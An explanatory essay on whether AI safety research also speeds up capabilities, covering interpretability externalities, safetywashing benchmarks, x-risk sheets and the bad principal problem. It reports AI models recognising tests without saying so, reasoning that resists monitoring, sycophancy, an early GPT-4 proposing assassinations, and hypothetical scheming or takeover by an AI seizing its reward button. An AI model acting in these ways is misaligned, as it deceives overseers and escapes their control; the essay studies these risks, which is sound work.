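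Secrecy helps because only what reaches AGI's eventual builders counts as leakage. Suppose the venture with 150 units of safety also produces 15 units of capability. It exceeds its limit if all of that capability gets out, but meets the limit if it keeps two-thirds of it secret. In the comments, however, one of the model's two creators doubted that a group could keep the tools for building AGI secret for more than about 20 years. He or she was also very worried by the thought of anyone having them.

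The limit shows whether the venture can get the safety work finished before AGI arrives, which is a stricter requirement than lowering risk. If the venture with 150 units of safety leaks 10, the safety work finishes 1.3 years after AGI arrives, compared with ten years after without the venture.

A more serious problem is the assumption that the venture's research doesn't affect anyone else's output. People publish mainly to affect other people's research. Suppose publication raises outside safety work from 100 to 150 units a year and outside capability work from 20 to 25. The venture's limit stays at 5, because the two changes cancel. If outside capability work rose to 30 instead, the limit would be zero. The venture's own leakage could be tiny in both cases, since most of the effect comes from what readers do with the research.

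### Interpretability before it worked

In 2023 the argument over publication centered on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the algorithms inside a neural network. Researchers at Anthropic had described "induction heads", parts of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that whatever word followed it will come next. *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* (Mckernon and Shovelain, 2023) quotes a report by Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan that two recent capability papers had cited this work as a core motivation, which the papers' authors had confirmed.

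*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* discusses two papers of this kind, known as H3 and Hyena. In both, researchers looked for a replacement for attention, the part of a transformer that compares every word in a text with the others. Doubling the length of the text quadruples the computation needed for attention, but only slightly more than doubles it for H3's alternative. The H3 researchers drew on the induction-heads work to sketch how an attention model could solve a simple recall task. The Hyena researchers wrote that their work "would not have been possible without" several sources of inspiration, including research on how transformers work inside.

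According to the case study, these papers would probably do little to shorten timelines, because this type of architecture seemed unlikely to become the best available. We also can't tell from an acknowledgment how long the researchers would have taken without the earlier work. But the example does show one way interpretability research can advance capabilities, since people who wanted to build better architectures read the earlier work and found it useful.

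Mckernon and Shovelain's other example, DeepMind's Chinchilla paper, is weaker. DeepMind found a better balance between a model's size and its amount of training data by training many models and comparing the results. This didn't require interpreting what happened inside any of them.

Soares, who had long supported interpretability, gave a more worrying forecast, which Mckernon and Shovelain also quote. He expected that if the field succeeded well enough to matter, it would "start stumbling across serious capabilities improvements before it saves us". In 2023, he thought the field was not yet close to such discoveries and still needed to grow, which secrecy would hinder. But he wanted researchers to move their work into private networks before the field reached that point.

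Hobbhahn and Chan also worried that the field might have been harmless only because its tools were still poor, since they thought a tool's usefulness for capabilities was probably proportional to its usefulness for alignment. If the two effects are proportional, better tools increase both without changing the ratio, and work that passes the test now will also pass it later. Soares's forecast is more pessimistic because it concerns the order in which the effects arrive. A discovery that helps developers in 2028 and safety researchers in 2032 has a poor ratio until 2032, and the race may end before then.

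### Which findings to hold back

Hobbhahn and Chan recommended deciding case by case how widely to share research. Work with high potential to advance capabilities should go first to a few trusted people, and work with little potential should go to everyone. Between those extremes, they listed options that reach increasingly wide audiences: a private document, a forum where many readers care about alignment, a public preprint and a major conference. They considered foundational insights into how networks learn the riskiest, because these could change how people design or train models. Techniques for detecting something inside a model seemed safer to them, and further evidence for an existing finding safer still.

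Two of their reasons for caution apply to dual-use research in general. First, researchers who wait can still publish later, but they can't take back a publication. Second, a few results have most of the impact, so a group that has published five minor papers without causing harm has learned little about whether a major one would be safe.

They also pointed out that publication can reduce a result's safety value directly. If researchers publish a test for deception, developers may train models to pass it, and those models may still deceive people in ways the test doesn't cover. In the formula for publishing, *a* is then greater than 1, because the test protects people better when fewer people know about it. Publishing such a test would increase risk even if the test contributed nothing to capabilities.

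Anthropic followed a similar policy. Olah, a co-founder who worked on interpretability there, wrote that the company considered no research area "blanket safe to publish". It weighed each release's safety benefit against the risk of speeding up AI, and formally reviewed difficult cases. Reviewers can consider the details of a particular result, but Anthropic also builds frontier models, so a result it doesn't publish can still reach its own capability researchers.

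Mckernon and Shovelain offered rules for choosing topics. They thought it much safer to study an AI's values than its plans, because developers could use knowledge of its plans to make it a better planner. They also thought explanations for people were much safer than explanations for AI systems, which might use them to improve themselves. They considered narrow work safer too, such as Neel Nanda's analysis of how one small network does modular arithmetic (arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock).

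They were less sure about symbol grounding, which means connecting a system's internal symbols to the things they stand for. It might help people give an AI human values, but it might also remove an important limit on what AI can do. A commenter thought the gain in control would outweigh the gain in ability.

Mckernon and Shovelain also considered what would happen if cautious researchers left interpretability. Companies might do the work anyway, less carefully and with more publicity. But Mckernon and Shovelain suspected that commercially minded researchers were already a large majority, so the cautious ones would change little by leaving and might do a lot of good elsewhere.

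### What interpretability had done by 2026

By 2025 there was more evidence that interpretability research affects capabilities. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) credits the discovery of induction heads with improving H3 and a later model called BASED. Other interpretability work improved vision transformers and ways of steering language models from inside. Potts says the list could be much longer, though he counts informal analysis of how networks learn as well as the more systematic work usually called interpretability.

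Potts was much less positive about safety, where he had no success story. In 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, flattering its users and agreeing with them too readily. People noticed the problem from the model's behavior, traced its causes by informal analysis, and fixed it with better training and instructions. As far as the public knew, nobody had used mechanistic analysis to find or solve it. Potts advised the field to look for methods that lead directly from analysis to better models, and to "diversify away from AI safety". If a safety researcher publishes for this audience, many readers will probably use the work openly for capabilities.

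The safety side has changed considerably since then. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working on problems that directly affect whether AGI goes well. Their motivating example came from Anthropic, where researchers altered the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make it less aware that it was being tested. This helps because a model that recognizes a test may behave better than it otherwise would.

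*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a method that trains one copy of a language model to describe the model's internal activity in ordinary English, and another to reconstruct that activity from the description alone. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where Claude believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Other methods supported these findings.

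Mckernon and Shovelain's distinction between explanations for people and explanations for AI is hard to apply here because both people and AI agents can read the descriptions. Agents that had them were better at investigating a deliberately misaligned model. The team also released its training code and trained versions for popular open models. Outside safety researchers can use these to audit those models, and developers can use them to examine their models' internal processing.

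In December 2026, Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had also shifted its priorities over the past year. The team had long aimed to understand models completely by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now concentrates more on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as catching misbehavior during training and use and investigating its causes. Anthropic runs production monitors based on tools that translate models' internal activity into text, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

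So interpretability now has the safety uses that Potts couldn't find in 2025. The shift may also improve its ratio of safety to capabilities gains, because a monitor for one kind of misbehavior helps an architecture designer less than a general account of how transformers learn. But nobody has measured how much either effect changes the risk of catastrophe, and general accounts are still in demand. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that individual neurons are much easier to understand than most researchers had thought. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of an early image model made sense, but 99 to 100 percent did after ordinary architectural improvements, with no change in size or training data.

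People had made those improvements to help networks learn, and the networks became more interpretable by accident, so capability research helped safety. If Cammarata's working hypothesis is right, interpretability research could also help capabilities, because finding out what makes a network hard to read might show developers how to make it learn better. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire, the startup where Cammarata works, about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's head was particularly interested in Cammarata's research. This is evidence of commercial demand, but a company could want such research for safety, capabilities or both.

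### When usefulness spreads a safety method

A safety method protects people only if developers use it. *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) argues that capability gains can therefore be an advantage. An alignment tax is what a developer gives up by building an aligned AI system instead of an unaligned one. The tax is negative if alignment makes the system more capable. Even developers who care nothing about catastrophe would then adopt the method to stay competitive.

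We can estimate the size of this effect with the earlier illustration, in which catastrophe has a 75 percent chance, or a cumulative hazard of 1.386. Suppose a method halves the hazard from every system that uses it but slightly reduces performance, so only developers responsible for 20 percent of the hazard adopt it. The chance of catastrophe falls to 71 percent. If another version improves performance, and developers responsible for 90 percent of the hazard adopt it, the chance falls to 53 percent. The second version is better as long as its effect on capabilities adds less than 0.485 to the cumulative hazard.

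The main example in *The case for a negative alignment tax* is RLHF, which all the major laboratories adopted because it improved their products. The post also quotes a 2022 finding from Anthropic that alignment training made models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters less capable but larger ones more capable. In a survey of over a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers, about 70 percent disagreed that people should avoid alignment research that might also advance capabilities.

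One commenter objected that RLHF improves performance only because reviewers reward helpful answers as well as harmless ones. Training for helpfulness alone would probably produce a more capable model, since it wouldn't refuse requests. Developers who adopt a method for its performance will keep the safety benefit only if they can't easily separate the two. The post's authors replied that in some methods the capability gain is integral to the method. The argument that developers will adopt safety along with performance is strong for those methods and fairly weak for the rest.

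Another commenter pointed out that alignment work could make AI more useful on average while safe transformative AI remained harder to build than the dangerous kind. The authors agreed. In Steiner's game, a technology can be safer and more profitable than its rivals and still be a step toward unsafe superintelligence.

A method's safety benefit can also fade while its commercial value remains. The post praised OpenAI's o1 models, which reason step by step before answering, for improving safety and capability together. People could also monitor that reasoning. But Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

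Interpretability could spread in the same way. Amodei wrote in 2025 that AI's opacity is an obstacle to using it where the law requires decisions to be explainable. A tool that provided real explanations would open those markets, so companies would pay for it. The tool would also put AI in charge of more decisions and bring in money for larger models.

### When a safety method brings deployment forward

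Developers hold back systems that fail in embarrassing or expensive ways. If a safety method fixes those failures but not the catastrophic ones, it may lead a developer to release a system that is safer than before but still too dangerous to use.

Suppose an AI system would have a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if released, but it misbehaves so visibly that its developer is only 20 percent likely to release it. The total risk is 0.2 × 10 = 2 percent. A new training method removes most of the visible misbehavior and lowers the chance of catastrophe if released to 6 percent, but the developer is now 90 percent likely to release the system. The total risk rises to 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 percent. With release this likely, the method would reduce risk on net only if it lowered the chance of catastrophe if released to below about 2.2 percent.

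Steiner describes a system that could fail in this way. An AI learns from a reward it receives whenever a person presses a button. While the AI is fairly weak, the best way to get the reward is to do what the person wants, so the method makes the AI more useful and seems to make it safe. A much smarter AI could instead plan to take control of the button. Each successful product would give the developer more confidence in the method and more money to build the system in which the method fails.

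The danger is greatest when failures appear suddenly. If the method worked slightly less well with each new model, the developer would see the problem growing and could stop. Early release might help, because people would learn from small accidents. The example also assumes that an unreleased system causes no harm and that no other system takes its place. If a rival would otherwise have released a system with the full 10 percent risk, the safer system could be an improvement. Game-theoretic models of competing developers explicitly include rivals' choices, since one company's release changes what the others gain by waiting.

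When a safety method also improves performance, careless developers have a reason to use it, which reduces risk, but careful developers also have a reason to release systems they would have held back, which increases risk. The reduction is larger when most of the danger comes from systems that companies would release anyway, and the increase is larger when visible failures are the main thing delaying a release.

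Methods for finding problems have an advantage over methods for fixing them, because a discovered problem makes a system look more dangerous and gives its developer a reason to delay release. For example, when the auditors of Claude Opus 4.6 discovered that the model sometimes recognized tests without saying so, they had reason to put less trust in its good behavior during those tests. But a clean result makes a system look safer, and if the method missed dangerous cases, the developer may release a system that it would otherwise have kept testing.

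## Why many projects cannot be labelled safety or capabilities

Comparing a project with a benchmark ratio requires deciding how much it advances safety and how much it advances capabilities. Four things make this very hard for many projects. Improving one property of an AI system can advance both. People mean different things by "safety". The benefit depends on whose intentions the system serves. Finally, the two effects have no common unit.

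### Truthfulness is partly a capability

Hendrycks and Mazeika split the goal of making a language model more truthful into accuracy, calibration and honesty. An accurate model has correct beliefs about the world. A calibrated model is right 70 percent of the time when it is 70 percent sure. An honest model reports what it believes. Improving accuracy is ordinary capability progress, so they advise researchers who want a clear gain in safety to work on calibration and honesty.

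Researchers can measure honesty separately from accuracy. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) uses one prompt to find out what a model believes and another to pressure it to say something false. A statement that contradicts the belief counts as a lie, while accuracy depends only on whether the belief matches the facts.

Suppose a model knows the right answer to 70 of 100 questions but lies about 10 of them, so it answers 60 truthfully. After a new kind of training, it knows 79 answers and lies about 4, so it answers 75 truthfully. Of the 15-point gain, 9 points come from knowledge and 6 from honesty. Someone who measured only truthfulness might credit all 15 to safety.

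In the MASK tests, larger models were more accurate but not more honest. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 86 percent for accuracy but 69 percent for honesty. Its honesty score was 74 percent with extended reasoning turned off.

In a post from the Pragmatic AI Safety series, Hendrycks and his co-authors say they chose honesty over truthfulness as a research goal because it makes capabilities externalities much easier to avoid. But they note that some remain. A lie detector could uncover knowledge hidden in a model, which developers might then use to make the model more useful. Companies are also more willing to release a chatbot that doesn't confidently state falsehoods, so honesty can bring in money for larger models.

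Some properties of AI systems can't be classed as only safety or only capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika give the example of an agent's world model, which it uses to predict the effects of its actions. Improving this model makes the agent more capable, but also less likely to cause harm by accident. Both effects come from better predictions, so researchers can't get one without the other.

### "Safety" can mean good manners

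According to *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), researchers usually measure a language model's safety by whether it refuses harmful requests, though recent work also counts helpfulness, such as explaining a refusal. A model that refuses to give bomb-making instructions is safer in one sense, but it might still deceive its developer or resist being shut down.

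*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of safety in the same models. After adjustment for general knowledge, models that did well on AgentHarm, which tests whether AI agents carry out harmful tasks, also tended to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The rank correlation was 0.72, on a scale from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. But the correlation between AgentHarm scores and avoiding blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios was only 0.13. With 19 models this is weak evidence, and the true relationship could be stronger, but it gives no reason to treat refusals as a measure of safety in general.

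AgentHarm also counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. An agent that tries to commit fraud but gets stuck therefore scores well. Training it to be more competent would make it look less safe, even if its intentions hadn't changed.

Preventing embarrassing behavior could even make a catastrophe more likely. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) argues that Microsoft could have used RLHF to make its Bing chatbot, Sydney, less blatantly misaligned, but that the same technique might not work on more capable systems. A well-behaved Sydney might then have given people a false sense of security. The real one made many people aware of alignment problems without causing much harm, so Microsoft's failure to fix it may have been good for the world. This is speculative, but it shows how a company can see a fix as safety work while people worried about catastrophe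 see it as a setback.

The vagueness also makes labels unreliable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) describes how capability research can acquire a safety label. People assume that anything from a safety team or a famous safety researcher is safety work. Companies present capability gains as safety gains to look responsible, and researchers do the same to win grants. Guest and colleagues expect mislabelling to be most likely when large funding programs define safety loosely. Mislabelling doesn't require dishonesty, since reasonable people can disagree about which effect of a project is larger.

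### Whose intentions the system serves

An aligned AI system does what its developer intends, which leads to what Guest and colleagues call the bad principal problem. If the principal, meaning whoever the system is aligned with, wants to misuse the system, better alignment makes the misuse easier. A totalitarian government, for example, could use a well-aligned system for mass surveillance with less fear that it would malfunction.

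Aligning a model with its user's intentions can be dangerous too. OpenAI first trained GPT-4 to be as helpful as possible, and only later to avoid harm. Guest and his co-authors quote a tester of the early version who posed as a radical opposed to AI. The model followed this user's intentions very closely and suggested assassinating named leaders in the field, with reasons for each.

Suppose an AI system has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if its principal is well-meaning, and better alignment would cut this to 10 percent. If the principal is malicious, better alignment would raise the chance from 30 to 60 percent, because the system would carry out harmful instructions more reliably. Better alignment then lowers risk on net only if the chance that the principal is malicious is below 25 percent, and researchers can't determine that chance by studying the alignment method.

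In *Position*, an ICML conference paper, Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue that governments and companies already use alignment methods for censorship and manipulation. The methods work the same way whatever their purpose. Developers can filter training data to remove weapons instructions or accounts of historical events. They can also train a model to refuse dangerous requests or political questions, and block dangerous or political answers after the model has written them.

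The main example is China, whose internet regulator reportedly makes companies test their models on 20,000 to 70,000 questions and prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the models must refuse. About half of those prompts concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Private companies can also influence their models' political answers. Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers from his company's model, Grok, that he disagreed with, and its political tone soon changed, apparently because of new hidden instructions.

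Ball and Hackemann don't want alignment research to stop, since unaligned systems can also do great harm. They consider the objection that the danger is exaggerated because governments can censor AI without alignment methods, for instance by banning foreign models, and because courts in democracies offer some protection. But alignment lets a government offer a useful model that spreads its views, which a ban can't do.

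On one view, people living under censorship might use jailbreaks to get information, much as they use virtual private networks to reach blocked websites. A method that stops all jailbreaks would then shield a government from its critics as well as protect the public from terrorists, which would change how we count work on jailbreaks.

How much this matters for net risk depends on what counts as a catastrophe. Censorship alone wouldn't permanently curtail humanity's potential, but a totalitarian government that nobody could remove might. Hendrycks and Mazeika would count such a government as a catastrophe, but Gan, who considers only a loss of control over AI, would not.

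The problem extends beyond censorship. An obedient AI system will help its user build an unsafe one. Interpretability tools can help a reckless developer as well as a careful one, and a truthful system will give correct answers to both. To judge whether a technical advance will make people safer, a researcher therefore needs a social model, meaning an account of who will get the advance and what they will do with it. The usual assumption that earlier AGI is more dangerous also depends on such a model. If unused computing power piled up during a delay, AGI might arrive later but become powerful much more suddenly.

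A safety improvement can also lead a developer to release a dangerous system. Guest and his co-authors call the range of safety levels where this happens a "dangerous valley". The valley exists because the developer bears only part of the harm. Suppose a company would gain $1 billion from releasing a system and lose $10 billion in a catastrophe that cost the world far more. It would release the system once the chance of catastrophe fell below 10 percent. Safety work that lowered the chance from 15 to 5 percent would therefore cause a dangerous release. Further work, perhaps using the same technique, would be very valuable if it lowered the chance from 5 to 0.1 percent.

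### No common unit

We can measure safety and capability in different units. But to calculate the ratio of safety progress to capability progress, we need a way to add up different kinds of safety progress, such as better monitoring and greater honesty.

Hendrycks and Mazeika's "nines of reliability" is one scale that would allow this. A system that avoids failure with probability p has −log₁₀(1 − p) nines, so 90 percent reliability is one nine and 99.9 percent is three. Each additional nine makes failure ten times less likely, whatever kind of work achieves it. However, nobody can observe p for catastrophes, so researchers have to rely on benchmark scores, which are harder to add up.

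*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) compared 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. A single underlying ability explained 47 percent of the variation in scores, while three abilities explained 77 percent. One of the three had benchmarks that reward refusing harmful requests at one end and a benchmark that penalizes refusing harmless requests at the other. A model could therefore look safer on some tests and worse on another by refusing more often.

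*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem among 56 benchmarks and 53 models. Benchmarks for the same kind of safety often ranked models quite differently. Whether two benchmarks both used a language model as the judge predicted their agreement better than whether they covered the same subject. The paper notes that weak agreement doesn't prove the benchmarks are bad, because a concept such as bias may have several parts.

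*Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) provides some evidence for a single safety scale. It tested 37 alignment behaviors, such as honesty and resistance to manipulation, and found that they formed a general factor, so models that did well on some tended to do well on others. Some of this correlation may come from testing all the behaviors within one framework, given what Desai and colleagues found about scoring methods. Even a real general factor wouldn't establish how much a higher score reduces the chance of catastrophe.

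The lack of a scale matters most when a project improves one kind of safety and worsens another. Suppose a project raises a model's honesty score by 10 points and lowers its resistance to jailbreaks by 5. If a point of each is equally important, safety improves by 5 points. If a point of jailbreak resistance is three times as important, safety falls by 5. Each kind of point should be weighted by how much it changes the chance of catastrophe. But anyone who knew these weights, and the equivalent weight for capability, could calculate the project's net effect directly, without a ratio.

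### What x-risk sheets ask of a paper

Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed that researchers fill in a 15-item existential risk sheet, or "x-risk sheet", for each safety paper.

The first eight questions concern safety. Researchers explain which dangers the work reduces directly, such as deception by AI, and which background conditions it improves, such as safety culture or the cost of safety features. They describe a future scenario in which the work could prevent a sudden, large-scale loss of life. They also tick boxes for possible weaknesses, including fragile results, dependence on human reliability, and a strong trade-off with economic usefulness.

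The next six concern the balance between safety and capabilities. Researchers explain how the work improves safety more than it improves general capabilities, and then argue the other side by naming a way it could speed up capabilities or bring on existential risks. They tick further boxes if:

- the work advances tasks that capabilities researchers usually study;
- it helps with general goals, such as reasoning, planning, efficiency, helpfulness or following clear instructions;
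- people's general cognitive ability or level of education strongly predicts how good they are at the skill in question;
- it improves safety along with other capabilities, or by advancing them.

RLHF would clearly get a tick for general goals. The last item leaves room for clarifications.

The completed examples show how much judgment this takes. One covers *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, a paper by Hendrycks and others that tests the morality of AI agents in 25 text-based games. To run their experiments in a reasonable time, the researchers modified a popular software library to generate text from the language model GPT-2 more efficiently. They acknowledge in the sheet that this contributed to capabilities, but they leave the boxes unticked because other tools already gave similar speedups. Their argument that the contribution was replaceable is reasonable, but they were judging their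 own work.

Another example is adversarial training, which teaches a model to withstand inputs designed to fool it. In the image classifiers that the paper studied, it improved safety but reduced ordinary accuracy and made training more expensive. According to the sheet, however, other researchers had used adversarial training to improve the overall performance of language models. The technique can therefore have opposite effects on capability in different kinds of model.

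The sheets make researchers state assumptions they would otherwise leave out. They don't produce a ratio or set a level at which the externalities become too great.

### The Safetywashing study

In 2024, Ren and his co-authors tested whether safety benchmarks measured anything different from general capability. They gave each model a capability score in three steps:

1. They collected the models' results on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense.
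2. They put the results on a common scale, so that every benchmark had the same average and the same spread.
3. They used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of results on which the models differ most. Each model's value on that combination was its capability score.

For the 26 chat models in the study, this one score accounted for about 71 percent of the variation across the capability benchmarks. The researchers then correlated it with each safety benchmark, scored so that higher always meant safer. They treated correlations below 0.4 as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another.

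| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, for research on supervising superhuman AI | 0.888 |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 0.822 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.812 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding social stereotypes | 0.285 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.499 |
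| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.668 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.875 |

About half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. A developer could improve its results on these by training a larger model and then advertise the improvement as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues called "safetywashing". They also noticed that scores on tests of moral knowledge rose with capability while scores on some tests of behavior fell, but they warned against relying on that distinction without measuring. The large negative figure for biosecurity is unsurprising because models with more general knowledge also know more about dangerous biology.

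These results describe models now several generations old, such as Llama 2 and Mixtral. Desai and her co-authors tested newer models and still found benchmarks that seemed to measure the wrong thing. Results on BBQ-accuracy, often the only bias test companies report for a new model, were closer to results on reasoning tests than to results on other bias tests. One BBQ item states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell, and a model might get this wrong because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly.

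Other studies found little connection between capability and safe behavior. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether AI agents tend to use dangerous capabilities, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular measure of general ability. Wang and colleagues found that among 21 models, those with more knowledge tended to be worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks, with a correlation of −0.44. In a larger group of 40 models, the correlation was only −0.16.

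Even the safety benchmarks that don't track capability don't measure a single quantity. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) used Ren's data to compare nine benchmarks that are largely independent of capability. Three jailbreak tests agreed closely, but many of the others were only very weakly related to one another. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, recommends reporting capability and robustness separately instead of combining them into one safety score.

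### Why a correlation doesn't show what a project causes

A correlation across models compares finished systems that differ in many ways, but the ratio test depends on the change that one project makes. A company that can afford more computing power may also pay for more safety training. Its models would then be both more capable and safer, even if neither property caused the other.

Small samples add to the problem. Wang and her co-authors at first found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety benchmarks across seven models, which looked like a trade-off. Across 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from those 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

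Even a strong and reliable correlation can mislead people about a particular project. Ren and his co-authors discuss the Brier score, which penalizes a model for the gap between its stated probabilities and the actual outcomes. In a simple version, the penalty is the squared calibration error plus p(1 − p), where p is the share of answers that are correct.

Suppose model A is always 70 percent sure and right 60 percent of the time, while model B is always 90 percent sure and right 80 percent of the time. Both are overconfident by 10 percentage points. But A's Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.01 + 0.24 = 0.25 and B's is 0.01 + 0.16 = 0.17, so B looks better calibrated only because it is more accurate. Across real chat models, accuracy had a correlation of 0.955 with the Brier score and 0.201 with a measure of calibration error alone.

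Suppose a project teaches model A to say it is 60 percent sure. Its Brier score falls from 0.25 to 0.24, and its accuracy stays the same. The Brier score is misleading for comparing different models, but here it correctly measures an improvement in calibration alone. Conversely, a method might improve both jailbreak resistance and reasoning, even though the two have little correlation across models.

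A high correlation suggests that part of the safety gain is replaceable. If larger models score better on a safety test, ordinary progress will probably improve the score anyway. Ren and his co-authors therefore advise safety researchers to focus on problems that will persist as models grow.

Researchers can measure how a method affects safety and capabilities by training the same model with and without it. This is much better evidence than a correlation, but it shows only the method's effects on the model itself, not on investors or later research.

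### When the ratio has no value

Some of these difficulties only make a project's ratio uncertain. Companies would have invested some particular amount in AI without RLHF, although nobody knows how much. Likewise, a malicious principal either will or won't get hold of an alignment method. Better evidence would narrow the range of estimates.

The better world model is different. Suppose each unit of safety lowers risk by 0.01 percentage points and each unit of capability raises it by 0.02, so that the benchmark is 2. The improvement lowers risk by 0.05 points in total. Three researchers agree about everything it will cause but describe it differently:

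| How the researcher counts it | Safety units | Capability units | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the effects together, as safety | 5 | 0 | Infinite |
| Some of the risks separately, as capability | 9 | 2 | 4.5 |
| More of the risks separately, as capability | 25 | 10 | 2.5 |

All three descriptions give the same total effect, so no experiment could show which is right. The ratio is undefined until someone chooses a way of counting. The improvement lowers risk under all three, so the sign of its net effect does not depend on that choice.

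All three ratios also pass the test, but only because the researchers chose numbers that fit a total they already knew. In practice nobody knows the total, so a fourth researcher might guess 10 units of safety and 6 of capability, a ratio of 1.7, and reject the same project. People could then argue for years about whether the project passes when they disagree about how to count.

A reasonable reply is that researchers can often compare two projects without measuring either exactly. Suppose project A raises a model's honesty score by 10 points and its jailbreak resistance by 4, with no change in general accuracy. Project B raises honesty by 8, jailbreak resistance by 2, and general accuracy by 3. If extra capability adds to risk and the projects are otherwise alike, A is better no matter how much weight honesty and jailbreak resistance each deserve.

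Rough weights can be enough to choose between two projects even when neither is better in every way. Suppose project C raises honesty by 2 points and jailbreak resistance by 12, again with no change in accuracy. A is better than C if a point of honesty is worth more than a point of jailbreak resistance, and worse if it is worth less. Two researchers can agree on which point is worth more without agreeing on how much either reduces the risk of catastrophe.

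Hendrycks and his co-authors roughly compare whole research areas. They expect that discouraging AI systems from gaining unnecessary power will reduce general capabilities, because it limits what those systems can do. They think work on AI that does moral philosophy could have few side effects on general capabilities, but only if researchers rely on existing capabilities and avoid making AI better at research in general. These judgments seem sensible, but experts won't always share them. Guest and his co-authors listed alignment efforts that they thought would reduce risk a lot relative to how much those efforts would increase AI's usefulness, and their reviewers sometimes disagreed with the examples.

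Comparisons like these also can't show whether a project is better than doing nothing. Project B is worse than project A but might still lower risk. To find out, someone has to weigh its gains in honesty and jailbreak resistance against its gain in accuracy, which is the comparison the ratio was supposed to make possible.

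## Improving AI systems' ability to do safety research

Most dual-use research raises AI capabilities as a side effect, but some safety researchers want to raise certain capabilities on purpose. They expect AI systems to do most safety research soon, so they want to train these systems in the skills this research requires, ideally before the systems learn skills that would make them dangerous.

Researchers trying to improve AI systems' ability to do safety research most often focus on conceptual reasoning. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2026) uses the term for reasoning about questions where evidence is limited, nobody can check the answer in practice, and people have to rely on argument. These include many questions in philosophy and the question of how to govern advanced AI. Models learn best from plentiful data and reliable feedback, so they are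 usually worse at such questions than at programming or mathematics.

### Why the order of skills might matter

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), by Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny, gives the fullest argument. They consider an AI company that is short of time, with less careful rivals close behind, and may have to let AI systems do nearly all the work of building safe successors, handling other dangers and deciding strategy. They think this would be hugely risky and would much prefer more time. If it has to happen, they want the company to use systems only slightly more capable than the job requires, because more capable systems are more likely to be scheming (pretending to be aligned while pursuing other goals).

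AI systems that take over safety research should roughly match top human experts in safety research and judgment. A company's models might reach that level in programming well before they reach it in philosophy or strategy. The company would then have to hand the research over to systems with poor judgment or wait for more capable ones that might be scheming. Better training in conceptual reasoning would let it hand the research over sooner and to less capable systems, which would also have more time to work before other dangers arrived.

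Greenblatt and Stastny suggest several ways to train these skills. Developers could use tasks that need similar judgment but are easy to score, such as forecasting. They could also collect arguments and ratings from human experts, or test which kinds of training carry over to the skills they want. Greenblatt and Stastny are much less keen on making AI more useful in general, since success would clearly speed up AI progress.

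Greenblatt and Stastny also describe a way the plan could fail. There is very little data on some safety questions, so answering them might require an AI that learns from a few examples as efficiently as the best human experts do. But an AI can train on far more data than anyone sees in a lifetime, so one that learned this efficiently might quickly become superhuman. The first system able to do the work would then already be extremely dangerous. They guess that the work doesn't require such efficient learning, but they aren't confident.

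*Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* (Wei Dai, 2026) proposes making AI systems better at strategy. Dai had hoped to make AI better at philosophy so that aligned systems could guide people through the arrival of more powerful ones, but came to think this might be too hard. Strategic competence might be easier to train because the goal is clearer and it builds on simpler kinds of strategy that models can already learn. A system that is good enough at strategy might realize that letting AI improve itself is too dangerous for now, and help people arrange a worldwide pause. Dai wants AI systems to advise and persuade people rather than just refuse to work on AI self-improvement, because a company can probably train refusal away.

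Dai warned that if the systems aren't aligned, they could use the same skill to take over. Commenters on Dai's post added that plenty of people already understand that building superintelligence now is a bad idea, but they can't get the world to coordinate. They also noted that companies might succeed in training their models to underestimate the risks of scaling up.

### How much faster safety work has to become

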